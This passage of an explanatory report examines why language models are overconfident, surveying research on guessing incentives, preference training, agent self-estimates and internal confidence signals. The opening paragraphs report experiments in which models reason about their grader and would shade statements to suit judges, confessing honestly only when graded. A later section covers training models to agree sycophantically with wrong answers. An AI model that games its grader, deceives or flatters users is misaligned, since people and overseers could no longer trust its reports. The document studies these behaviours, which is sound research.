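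This experiment used artificial beliefs and versions of o3 that OpenAI did not release, so it does not establish that models in public use behave this way. But it suggests that reinforcement learning alone can push a model in this direction, and developers have seen related signs elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on cases where the model reasons about how it will be graded. Højmark and colleagues cite a similar finding from Anthropic, whose monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes.

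A model of this kind would deliberately state *s* instead of *p*, and would adjust *s* to suit whoever was judging. It would also confess honestly as long as it believed confessions were graded for honesty. Barak and colleagues propose mixing confession training into all of OpenAI's ordinary reinforcement learning, so that models don't learn to be candid only in what look like safety tests. That would make honest confession a more general habit, but it would not settle what a reward-seeking model does in deployment once it has concluded that nobody is grading the confession.

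## Do models escape the ego and reputation that distort human confidence?

Models escape the ego and concern for reputation that distort human confidence, but training can still distort their confidence by rewarding bluffing directly. A model that earns credit for right answers and nothing for admitting ignorance will learn to guess, whether or not it cares what anyone thinks of it. Escaping the human motives therefore doesn't make models better calibrated to start with. The main benefit is that a developer can change a reward more easily than anyone can change a person's wish to look competent.

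The hopeful view is that models have no ego or reputation to protect. A consultant who says "I don't know" may lose a client, and an expert who has defended a forecast in public finds it painful to give up. A model has no promotion to win and, in most uses, no memory of the conversation afterwards, so it should lose nothing by admitting doubt or finding out that it was wrong. If vanity and fear for their careers keep people overconfident, models should start out better calibrated and need less correction.

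### How self-image and status raise confidence

People like to think well of themselves, and Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, showed that the prospect of gaining from others' good opinion can raise their opinion of themselves further. Participants did a demanding cognitive task, and the researchers then told half of them that they could earn money by convincing other people, in a short face-to-face conversation, that they had done well. When everyone privately estimated their own performance, those who expected to persuade others were significantly more overconfident, apparently because they had convinced themselves first. The researchers also used noisy feedback to raise some participants' confidence at random, and this made them more persuasive.

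Overconfidence may even benefit the people who have it. *Talking the talk not walking the walk* (2026), a theoretical paper accepted by *Psychological Review*, argues that overconfidence can be a credible signal of ability, because capable people lose less from the bad decisions it causes and gain more from looking capable. On this view, trainees could lose an advantage by becoming calibrated, and the paper disputes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's advice to try to eliminate the bias.

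Ego explains only part of human overconfidence. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees were overconfident about city populations, even though little was at stake for their reputations. Koriat and colleagues reduced overconfidence by having people write down reasons against their answers, which doesn't address vanity. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a well-known account by Moore and Healy that doesn't depend on vanity either. In this account, people have imperfect information about how well they have done, so their estimates stay too close to the middle, which is too high on hard tasks and too low on easy ones. Removing ego would therefore leave some human overconfidence in place, and there is no reason to expect the absence of ego to prevent overconfidence in a model.

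### Why guessing pays

A model can produce confident falsehoods before any reward is involved. In pretraining, the first stage of training, it learns to predict the next word of text. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that this leads to errors even if the text contains none. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It has learned what a birthday looks like, but it has no pattern for working out a particular person's. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, they got three different expansions, all wrong.

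Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but scoring by accuracy discourages this. Suppose a model taking a 100-question test is sure of 60 answers, all of them right, and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it admits ignorance on those 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, it gets about eight more right and 32 wrong, and scores about 68. If each wrong answer lost a point, guessing would score about 36 and admitting ignorance would still score 60. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares the usual scoring to a multiple-choice test, in which a wild guess might earn a point but a blank never does.

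Suppose that during reinforcement learning a model produces 32 responses to a hard question, 30 of them guesses and two of them "I don't know", and six of the guesses are right. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the average reward is about 0.19. The update makes the six right guesses more likely and the other 26 responses less likely, treating "I don't know" the same as a wrong guess. Over many questions, guesses sometimes score above average and "I don't know" never does, so the model gradually stops saying it. A person might guess in order to look clever, but the model can learn to guess without any such wish.

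Accuracy scores can favour a model that guesses over one that abstains when unsure. On SimpleQA, the set of obscure factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three-quarters of its answers wrong. GPT-5-mini declines many questions and makes far fewer errors, but its accuracy is slightly lower. This is evidence about how people compare finished models. It doesn't show how the scores affect training, because Kalai and colleagues did not train the same model with and without credit for abstaining.

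The argument also explains guessing better than it explains high stated confidence. Accuracy-only training neither rewards nor penalizes stated confidence, yet Damani and colleagues' accuracy-only model stated close to 100% almost every time, so the high confidence must have another cause. One likely cause is the text that models learn from, where people seldom attach a probability to an answer.

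Reputation can still affect models through their developers' interest in ranking well on benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues found that the vast majority of the popular benchmarks they surveyed mark answers only as right or wrong, so abstaining counts as failure. They then tried a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy. A company that wants to lead a ranking therefore has a reason to leave the safeguard out.

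Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the scoring rule in the question, an approach they call an open rubric. When they told the models how much credit they would get for abstaining, the safeguard improved the score at every level of credit they tried. (With no credit for abstaining, the safeguard picked the better of two answers instead.) The models also abstained more often as the credit rose, but not often enough. When abstaining earns 75% credit, an answer is worthwhile only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Without the safeguard, fewer than 75% of the answers each of the four models chose to give were right, so all four would have scored better by never answering. They would also have scored better by never answering when the credit was 90%. Telling a model that it is free to admit doubt helps, but it leaves a lot of overconfidence that fear of embarrassment can't explain.

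### Raters who prefer a confident tone

Most chatbots also go through preference training. Human raters compare pairs of responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which one they will prefer, and reinforcement learning then optimizes the chatbot to score highly on the reward model. Raters often can't tell which of two answers is correct. If they lean towards the one that sounds more confident, the chatbot learns to sound confident, even though it has no status to gain. The raters are a similar audience to Schwardmann and van der Weele's listeners, who found confident people more persuasive.

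In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found this bias in the reward models themselves, which tended to give higher scores to responses with high stated confidence, whatever their quality. Earlier studies had found that models were less well calibrated after instruction and preference training than before it, but those comparisons can't show which part of the training made calibration worse, since raters reward many things besides tone.

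One of those things is agreement. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tried to measure its effect on calibration by comparing three copies of Qwen3-8B. Sahoo left the first alone and trained the second on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers. The third was trained by reinforcement learning, gaining a point for agreeing with a wrong answer planted in the prompt, losing a point for contradicting it, and gaining 0.2 for hedging. It could earn up to half a point more for words that express certainty.

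On 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.097 for the untouched copy, 0.099 for the trivia copy and 0.103 for the sycophantic copy. The differences are in the expected direction but tiny, and the sycophantic copy's ECE was not statistically distinguishable from the untouched copy's (p = 0.38) or the trivia copy's (p = 0.41). If the training had no effect, chance would produce gaps this large about four times in ten. After Sahoo applied a standard statistical correction to all three copies, the sycophantic copy had a lower ECE than the untouched one, 0.042 against 0.060. The experiment did not show the "collapse" in the paper's title, which is what Sahoo thinks stronger training would lead to.

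The experiment is a weak test. The training was short and worked against the model's existing behavior, since the model had corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts before training began. Sahoo measured confidence from the probabilities that the model assigned to the four options, so the results don't show whether its wording became more assured, even though the training partly rewarded assured wording. Because the reward combined agreement with confident wording, even a large effect would not have shown which of them was responsible. The study therefore doesn't establish that sycophancy harms calibration, though it may well do so.

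Training can also make models underconfident. *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) describes excessive caution in Claude Opus 4.6 and other forecasting agents, and raises the possibility that preference training against overconfidence contributed to it. If so, the direction of the bias depends on what a developer's raters reward, much as an analyst may learn to hedge in an office that punishes confident mistakes.

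### Agents that expect to succeed

The clearest evidence that overconfidence doesn't need an ego comes from software engineering. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 programming tasks to agents built on GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of changes to real software that average 107 lines across about four files. An agent succeeded if its change passed hidden tests. GPT succeeded on 35% of the tasks, Gemini on 22% and Claude on 27%.

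For each task, a second agent built on the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success. Before the work began, it could read the task and the existing code but could not run anything. During the work, it saw what the first agent had done after 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps. After the work, it reviewed the finished change. Kaddour and colleagues also ran a version of this final review that they call adversarial, in which they instructed the second agent to look for bugs before giving an estimate. The average estimates, to within a point, were as follows.

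| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After 25% of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| After 50% of the steps | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| After 75% of the steps | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Ordinary review of the finished work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Adversarial review of the finished work | 61% | 62% | 47% |

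In the ordinary review, the agents' estimates were too high by 34 to 55 percentage points. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees were overconfident by about six points before any training. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but the agents were clearly overconfident even though they had no careers to protect. Their errors were also mostly in one direction. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

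Three-quarters of the way through its tasks, Claude's average estimate was 17%, ten points below its true success rate. This is the one exception to the abstract's claim that all results show overconfidence. Claude's low estimates were no more informative than its earlier, overly high ones. Confidence fell during the work whether or not the task was going to succeed, and Claude's fell slightly further on tasks that succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38). The estimates rose again once the change was finished.

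Seeing finished work may be part of the problem. For all three models, AUROC was slightly higher for estimates made before the work than for those made in the ordinary review, at 0.62 against 0.58 for GPT, 0.53 against 0.51 for Gemini and 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant alone, but they are all in the same direction. In one case, an agent gave a 45% chance of success in advance because the solution depended on a technical name that it couldn't look up. The reviewer, shown a sensible-looking change, gave 82%, but the change failed.

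Adversarial review reduced overconfidence in every model. Compared with ordinary review, it lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini, and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. In one task, the ordinary reviewer approved a plausible one-line change and gave it an 85% chance of success. The adversarial reviewer identified that a later step would drop the new field and gave the change a 25% chance, and the change did fail. Adversarial review cost about 52 cents a task, compared with 23 cents for ordinary review.

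How much of this improvement reflects better judgment depends on the model. GPT lowered its estimates by 11 points on successful tasks and 12 on failures, so it had become less confident across the board, as human trainees do. A statistical correction of its ordinary estimates would have worked far better, with an ECE of 0.01. Gemini lowered its estimates by 5 points on successes and 18 on failures, and Claude by 8 and 16. This suggests that they found real faults, although neither result is statistically significant. Even after adversarial review, all three models had worse Brier scores than an agent that stated the model's true success rate for every task: 0.31 against 0.23 for GPT, 0.51 against 0.17 for Gemini, and 0.26 against 0.20 for Claude.

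Kaddour and colleagues also tested whether models favour their own work, using 25 tasks. GPT rated its own changes at 74% and Gemini's at 51%, while Gemini rated its own at 72% and GPT's at 91%. Both models preferred GPT's changes, and GPT had the higher success rate on the full set of tasks, so its apparent preference for its own work may partly reflect that work's quality. The estimates were too high regardless of which model wrote the code.

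### Playing an expert

Some model behaviour looks like ego. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B to play an expert in a subject, a layman or a randomly chosen person. In each role, the model estimated how many of ten science questions it could answer correctly, and answered them in a separate prompt. All three gave higher estimates as experts and lower ones as laymen, but their accuracy stayed roughly the same.

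Llama and Claude were also less confident when playing a woman than when playing a man, and less confident when playing an adult under 25 or over 54 than one aged 25 to 54. GPT-4o's estimates barely changed. The paper is inconsistent on race, in one place describing the Asian persona as more confident and in another as less confident. All three models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

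A person who became more confident in their answers after putting on a white coat would be influenced by status, but a model whose stated confidence changes with the role it is given may just be following the prompt. A layman probably would get fewer physics questions right, so a low estimate is accurate for that character. The estimate doesn't match the model's accuracy because the model estimates as the layman but answers with all its usual knowledge. This is still a problem for anyone who relies on the estimate. A developer who opens a prompt with "you are a leading cardiologist" may raise the model's stated confidence without making it any better at cardiology.

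The ordinary assistant is a kind of character that the model has put together from human text and later training. Experts in that text sound sure of themselves partly because of ego and concern for their reputation, motives that models lack. A model that imitates them can still pick up their confidence, often without their expertise.

### Standing by its own answer

People and models both tend to grow more confident in a choice after making it. Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 100 SimpleQA questions. When the model answered a set of questions and then estimated its score, it expected to get 78% right but got 36%. When it made the estimate without answering, it expected 25%, and it again got 36% right when it answered separately. On an easier set of factual questions, where it got 74% right, the two estimates were close, at 78% and 75%. But estimating first can make models too cautious on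 easy material. On college biology, for example, Llama got 90% right either way, but its expected calibration error was 0.01 when it answered first and 0.17 when it estimated first.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model treats an answer differently because it is the model's own. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B which of two figures was the latitude of a city, then gave it a chance to change its answer. In some trials the model could see its first answer, and in others the researchers had replaced it with "xx". Experimenters can't hide a first answer from people in this way, because people would remember what they had said. The researchers also varied whether the prompt reported advice from another model, and the adviser's stated accuracy.

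Averaged over all kinds of advice, the model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it couldn't see it and 13.1% when it could. With no advice at all, it never changed an answer that it could see. Seeing the answer also raised its confidence by about 21 percentage points, though it contained no new information about the city. (Confidence here means the calibrated probability that the model assigned to the option, not a number that it stated.)

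Kumaran and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations for the effect. The model was not merely copying, because when they planted obviously wrong answers to a question about which of two numbers was even, it changed them 74.5% of the time. It was also not just relying on the prompt more than its memory, because the effect was about as strong with invented cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt.

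The most suggestive result is that the effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model of similar size. The model switched 33.2% of the time with that answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden. A model reasoning well would do the opposite and give more weight to the other model's answer, which is some evidence, than to its own earlier answer, which only repeats what it already knew.

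Pride seems a poor explanation for this, because proud people resist criticism and Gemma gave in to it in the same experiments. When the adviser disagreed and the first answer was hidden, the model lowered its confidence on average 2.58 times as much as the evidence justified. Suppose it is 80% sure and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to about 63%. A drop 2.58 times as large would take it to about 36%, and it would switch answers. When the adviser agreed, the model changed its confidence by close to the right amount. Even when it could see its own answer, it reacted to disagreement about twice as strongly as it should have.

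Kumaran and colleagues attribute one effect to a drive for self-consistency and the other to an oversensitivity to contradiction that may come from preference training. The drive for self-consistency has a human parallel that has little to do with status. In a perception experiment they describe, people first judged which way a field of moving dots was drifting, then estimated the exact direction, and their estimates leaned towards the judgment they had just made. In models, both effects may simply come from imitating text. Speakers in most written conversations stand by what they said unless someone objects, so a model trained to continue such conversations would learn to stand by its answers and to give way when challenged.

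A model's stated confidence also seems to reflect its commitment to an answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions, rate their confidence, and later decide whether to give each answer to a user or say "I don't know". In four models that answered without extended reasoning, confidence ratings chosen from a scale of labels only weakly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.65. The AUROC was 0.05 to 0.26 higher for predicting whether the model would give the answer. When a person has staked their reputation on a claim, their confidence is also a better guide to whether they will stand by it than to whether it is right, but nothing in the experiment suggests that the models had anything at stake.

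### Which human remedies still apply

Several ways of getting people to report doubt honestly work by making it less risky to admit. Forecasters can submit their estimates anonymously, and a manager can promise not to punish anyone for saying "I'm not sure". For a model, the penalty for admitting doubt comes from the training reward, so reassurance can help much less. The developer has to change the reward itself, by giving credit for abstaining or for accurate stated confidence during training. Rewards that remove the incentive to bluff already exist for questions with an answer key.

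Remedies that change how people weigh evidence carry over to models better. Adversarial review, which resembles Koriat and colleagues' exercise of writing down reasons against one's answer, helped all three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested. Organizations also ask outsiders to check important work because authors become attached to it. A developer can go further with a model by hiding its first answer or attributing it to someone else, which removes the attachment that Kumaran and colleagues found. But this attachment is only a small part of the problem, since Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers were fresh copies judging a change that another agent had written, and they were still badly overconfident.

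Changing the reward is more powerful, but it has to cover every stage of training that affects how sure the model sounds. A model might learn good calibration on mathematics and trivia, then lose some of it in preference training if the raters like a confident tone. No experiment described here tests that sequence. The obvious precaution is to measure calibration after each stage and check whether the reward model scores the same wrong answer higher when it is stated more confidently.

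Developers also need an incentive to do this, but rankings based on accuracy discourage it. The loss in accuracy may be smaller than it looks. GPT-5-mini scored slightly below o4-mini on SimpleQA because it so often declined to answer, but it was more accurate than o4-mini when Kalai and colleagues included the scoring rule in the question.

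## Does a model's stated confidence come from its internal uncertainty?

A model's stated confidence comes partly from its internal uncertainty. In the models whose internals researchers have studied, stated confidence depends on a signal that forms while the model is answering, rather than being made up on request. But this signal is only a rough guide to whether the answer is right, and the model often contains better information that its stated confidence leaves out. Training that rewards calibration seems to make stated confidence reflect more of that information, though there is little evidence on how it does so. People also infer their confidence from indirect cues, so models differ from them only in degree. The difference still counts against models, because their stated confidence can change for reasons that have little to do with the truth.

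### How researchers look for a connection

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model represents it with a long list of numbers called activations. A token's activations can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones.

A probe is a simple formula that predicts something from activations. A researcher might record a model's activations at the end of 1,000 trivia answers, fit a probe on 800 of them to predict which answers are right, and test it on the other 200. If the probe does well, the activations contain information about correctness. But the model may not use this information, just as a patient may not feel an infection that a blood test reveals.

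Researchers test what a model uses to state its confidence by changing its activations and checking whether the stated confidence changes. In steering, they subtract the average activations on low-confidence answers from the average on high-confidence ones, then add or remove that difference while the model works on a new question. In patching, they copy activations from one run of the model into another.

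Researchers can also compare stated confidence with the probabilities the model assigns to the answer's tokens, or with how often its answers agree across repeated samples. If a model names Canberra as Australia's capital in nine samples out of ten, its behaviour shows little uncertainty, whatever confidence it states.

An internal source doesn't make stated confidence accurate. A fuel gauge can be connected to the tank and still give the wrong reading.

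### A signal stored just after the answer

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model works out its confidence only when asked, or forms it while answering and retrieves it later. They showed Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and the answer it had already given, followed by a line break, instructions to rate its confidence, and a final colon. The activations at the line break can't depend on the request for a rating, which comes later in the text. If steering those activations changes the rating, the model must already have begun to form its confidence there.

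Steering at the line break raised and lowered the rating, with the largest effect in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the final colon also changed the rating, but mainly in layers 30 to 35, as expected if the signal travels from the line break to the colon. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

The researchers then swapped line-break activations between questions. Putting the activations from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one lowered the confidence rating, although the text of the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between two high-confidence answers did not lower it. In another test, the researchers replaced the answer's activations with averages, which pushed the rating to the lowest level. Restoring the original activations at the line break recovered part of the lost confidence.

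They found much the same pattern in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and on mathematics and exam questions. In Magistral Small, which reasons at length before answering, the signal was more spread out. Together, these interventions are good evidence that stated confidence has an internal source.

Stated confidence draws on more than the probability of the answer's tokens. Several measures of token probability together explained only 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. In another analysis in the paper, the activations explained about 75%. Kumaran and colleagues interpret these activations as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

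However, this richer evaluation doesn't seem to make Gemma's stated confidence better than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. The stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, while the average probability of the answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.75.

### Acting on internal confidence

Models also act on something like internal confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then repeated them with an option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. The main predictor of abstention was its confidence on the first pass, measured from its token probabilities after a statistical correction. A ten-point rise in that confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Question difficulty, measured by how often GPT-4o answered correctly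 over repeated runs, added little to the prediction.

The researchers told GPT-4o to abstain when its confidence fell below a given threshold, but it followed this instruction only loosely. According to their fitted model, GPT-4o abstained half the time at a threshold of 46% even when it was 80% confident.

Gemma 3 27B abstained 66.5% of the time when steered most strongly towards low confidence and 7% of the time when steered most strongly towards high confidence. This is weaker evidence than the size of the change suggests, because the steering direction already partly encoded abstention. The researchers built it from the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in the option to abstain.

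A later study by Kumaran avoids this problem. It took the direction from confidence ratings that Gemma 4 31B gave before the prompt mentioned abstaining, and removed the part shared with token probabilities. Steering towards low confidence still made the model abstain more often.

The signal that Gemma 3 acted on was only weakly related to whether its answers were right. When steered most strongly towards low confidence, the model answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. When steered most strongly towards high confidence, it answered 93% and got 53.7% right. If steering changed only which questions the model answered, it got about 51% of the additional questions right, so they were only slightly harder for it than the ones it answered when steered towards low confidence.

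Probes gave a similar result. Just before Gemma 3 answered, its activations explained 39% of the variation in its stated confidence and 58% in its corrected token probabilities. But a probe for correctness at the same point had an AUROC of only 0.59, so the activations contained little information about whether the answer would be correct, or little that a simple probe could find.

This seems to conflict with the study of the line break, in which steering at the last token before the answer had no effect on stated confidence. The difference in tasks probably explains the conflict. In a multiple-choice test, the model can weigh the options before it answers because they are already in the prompt, but with an open question it has no answer to evaluate until it writes one. The abstention study also steered the model's choice of whether to answer, rather than its confidence rating. In addition,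 a probe can detect information at a position that the model doesn't use when it produces the rating.

### Does the signal measure correctness or commitment?

Kumaran found that a model's stated confidence predicts whether it will stand by its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. This could happen even if stated confidence is purely an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model estimates its chance of being right, with some error, and withholds every answer below 60%. The estimate will predict the model's decisions perfectly but its correctness only imperfectly.

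To test this explanation, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. In four models that answered without extended reasoning, the remainder still predicted whether the model would abstain (median AUROC 0.64) but not whether its answer was right (median AUROC 0.49). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence includes a readiness to commit that is separate from the evidence for the answer.

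The test does not rule out that a familiar name in an answer misleads the model, raising both its confidence rating and its willingness to give the answer. The remainder would then predict the decision but not correctness, even if the rating were a sincere but mistaken estimate of correctness. A person who is sure of a false memory also reports high confidence and stands by the answer. Under either explanation, someone who reads the rating as a probability of being right will be misled.

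Activations showed the same imbalance. A probe applied immediately after Gemma 4 31B answered, before the prompt mentioned abstaining, predicted whether it would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66. Even with extended reasoning, stated confidence predicted whether the model would abstain better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of reasoning model and dataset.

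### What stated confidence leaves out

Part of the problem is a general push towards high numbers. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced this push in two models with about three billion weights each. The models answered factual questions and then rated their confidence from 0 to 99. Where a model was wrong, the researchers replaced its answer with the correct one and measured the rating again. Sometimes the rating was much lower for the correct answer than for the model's own wrong one. The researchers used these cases to find the components that had pushed the rating up.

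A small part of each network produced most of the preference for high confidence ratings. When the researchers kept less than 0.6% of the connections, at least about 70% of the preference remained, and when they removed those connections instead, 74 to 79% of it disappeared. Largely the same components were involved across different sets of questions, and their effect hardly depended on whether the answer was right. These components seem to raise confidence by default, perhaps because earlier training favoured a confident tone.

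Weakening the components improved calibration. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, steering cut the ECE of Qwen2.5-3B from 0.49 to 0.11. For Llama-3.2-3B, replacing the components' activations with fixed averages cut the ECE from 0.57 to 0.02. Steering, a gentler method, left Llama with a higher ECE of 0.06 but a better Brier score, 0.146 against 0.161, probably because replacing the activations had also removed useful differences between ratings.

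Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, argue that models encode how likely they are to be right separately from the confidence they state. They fitted one probe while Qwen2.5-7B was only answering questions, to predict how often it would get each one right over 50 attempts. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with how often the model was actually right. They fitted another probe while the model was rating its confidence without answering.

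Each probe relies on a direction in the model's activations. Cosine similarity, which compares two directions, is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The similarity between these two probes' directions stayed below 0.04. With a different method of finding the directions, it reached 0.26 when the prompt asked only for a rating, but fell to −0.63 when the prompt asked for an answer and a rating together.

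This is weaker evidence of separation than it may seem, because a model of this size has thousands of activations at each layer, and most pairs of directions in such a large space are almost perpendicular. Two probes can also use different directions to predict correlated quantities. The prompts also differed, so some of the contrast may come from the difference between answering a question and rating one's ability to answer it.

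Miao and Ungar's result is also compatible with a signal stored just after the answer. They mostly used activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and so were not looking at the line break where Kumaran and colleagues found the signal. (They report that activations from the end of the answer gave similar steering results.)

Their practical test is more persuasive. They used the accuracy probe to estimate the model's chance of being right, then steered its stated confidence to match. This made calibration four to seven times better, so the model contained useful information about its accuracy that its ordinary stated confidence did not reflect.

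The same thing happens in forecasting. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model was right 70% of the time when it stated 93% confidence, and 44% of the time when it stated 75%. A probe on its activations had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044, against 0.093 for the stated probabilities. Some of that advantage comes from fitting the probe to answers already marked right or wrong. But the probe was also better calibrated on questions from sources outside the training data. On one sports source, its ECE was 0.064, against 0.178 for the stated probabilities.

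A model may miss a fault in its working because the result looks reasonable. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe could detect that a calculation was running on corrupted input, but the model's stated confidence depended mostly on whether the output looked plausible. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking a model to report its internal probabilities did not by itself make its stated confidence follow them. The tone of the prompt could also raise stated confidence without making it match those probabilities any better.

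A small model's stated confidence can leave out nearly all of its internal information about uncertainty. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) found that Gemma 3 4B gave near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions, although only 57.2% were right. Its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. An uncertainty measure based on the probabilities of its first answer token reached 0.70, and a probe on its last layer reached 0.81.

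Model size probably explains some of the disagreement between studies. Gemma 3 27B, from the same family, reached 0.71 on trivia using only its stated confidence, though with a different prompt. The type of question also matters. Even the larger models in Kumaran's study scored below 0.71 on multiple-choice questions with plausible wrong options.

### What training changes inside a model

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) examined a model before and after training with a calibration reward. The reward was 2*q* − *q*² for a right answer at confidence *q* and −*q*² for a wrong one. This is the RLCR reward in another form, since 1 − (1 − *q*)² equals 2*q* − *q*².

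The training worked well on factual questions. Accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%, while the ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166. The trained model would have had a Brier score of 0.230 if it had stated its average accuracy every time, so its stated confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Training made a surprisingly narrow change inside the model. It greatly altered the probabilities of the digit that expressed confidence but hardly affected those of the reasoning tokens. The activations at that digit also kept nearly the same overall arrangement in every layer. Before training, the model gave mostly high digits to both right and wrong answers, but afterwards it gave low digits to many of the wrong ones.

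Guo and colleagues conclude that the model already had a weak internal confidence signal, which training sharpened and connected to its stated confidence. Koriat and colleagues similarly proposed that people's feeling of doubt stays much the same while they learn to translate it into better numbers. On this point, the human precedent fits better than the reward formula would suggest, since training with that formula can also change the model's reasoning and answers.

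The evidence is not conclusive. Comparing the overall arrangement of activations can miss a small change that greatly affects one digit of the stated confidence. Training might have taught the model to base that number on a new cue, such as the type of question, instead of on its existing internal uncertainty. A better test would alter the trained model's internal uncertainty and check whether the stated number changes accordingly. Guo and colleagues did some experiments of this kind, but they call the results suggestive because they changed the state of only one token.

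Training a model to express doubt while it is still reasoning changed its internal processing more deeply. Guo and colleagues taught a model to write a special marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and earned 0 with it. The share of wrong answers with the marker rose from 38% to 59% across six datasets. The activations in later layers moved steadily away from those of the original model, so the training seems to have created a new signal instead of relabelling an existing one.

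Cacioli tried training a model by imitation instead of rewards, and registered the plan before collecting any data. The model gave ten sampled answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions. The target confidence rose in steps from 5% if none of the ten was right to 95% if all were. The model then trained on its most common answer and the target confidence. Under the plan, training used only the questions on which the most common answer was right, so that the model would not learn to repeat mistakes.

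The filter was a precaution, but it ruined the experiment. It left 1,107 questions, nearly all with a target of 95%, so the model trained on almost no examples of low confidence. Cacioli then dropped the filter and trained the model on all 2,000 questions.

| | Before training | Training as planned | Training on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.554 | 0.509 | 0.774 |
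| Accuracy | 57.2% | 49.6% | 49.7% |
| Answers at near-maximum confidence | 97.7% | 98.4% | 49.8% |

The second attempt greatly improved discrimination on new trivia questions. A control model, trained on the same answers with the confidence targets shuffled at random, had an AUROC of 0.501, so the improvement did not come just from practising the format. But Cacioli chose this version after seeing the first one fail, and no one has yet repeated it. Accuracy fell by almost the same amount in both versions, so learning from wrong answers can't be the main reason for the drop.

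The trained model also stated only two confidence levels, 95% and 5%. It was right on 77% of the answers it gave at 95% and 22% of those it gave at 5%, for an ECE of about 0.18. It had learned to separate answers that were more likely to be right from those that were less likely, but both confidence levels were too extreme.

The targets counted how many of the model's samples were *right*, which requires an answer key, although Cacioli describes this training as distilling self-consistency, the agreement between samples, into stated confidence. A model that gave the same wrong answer ten times would be perfectly consistent, but its target would be 5%. The training therefore trained the model on its errors as well as its uncertainty. Scoring samples against an answer key also explains why the count of right samples had an AUROC of 0.999, since a model that has answered a question correctly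 ten times out of ten will almost certainly do so again.

The result shows that a small model can learn to produce useful information about its answers, but it doesn't show that this information comes from the model's internal uncertainty. The earlier experiment by Steyvers and colleagues came closer to showing this, because it based the training targets on agreement between samples and used the answer key only to set the confidence for each level of agreement.

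### People infer their confidence too

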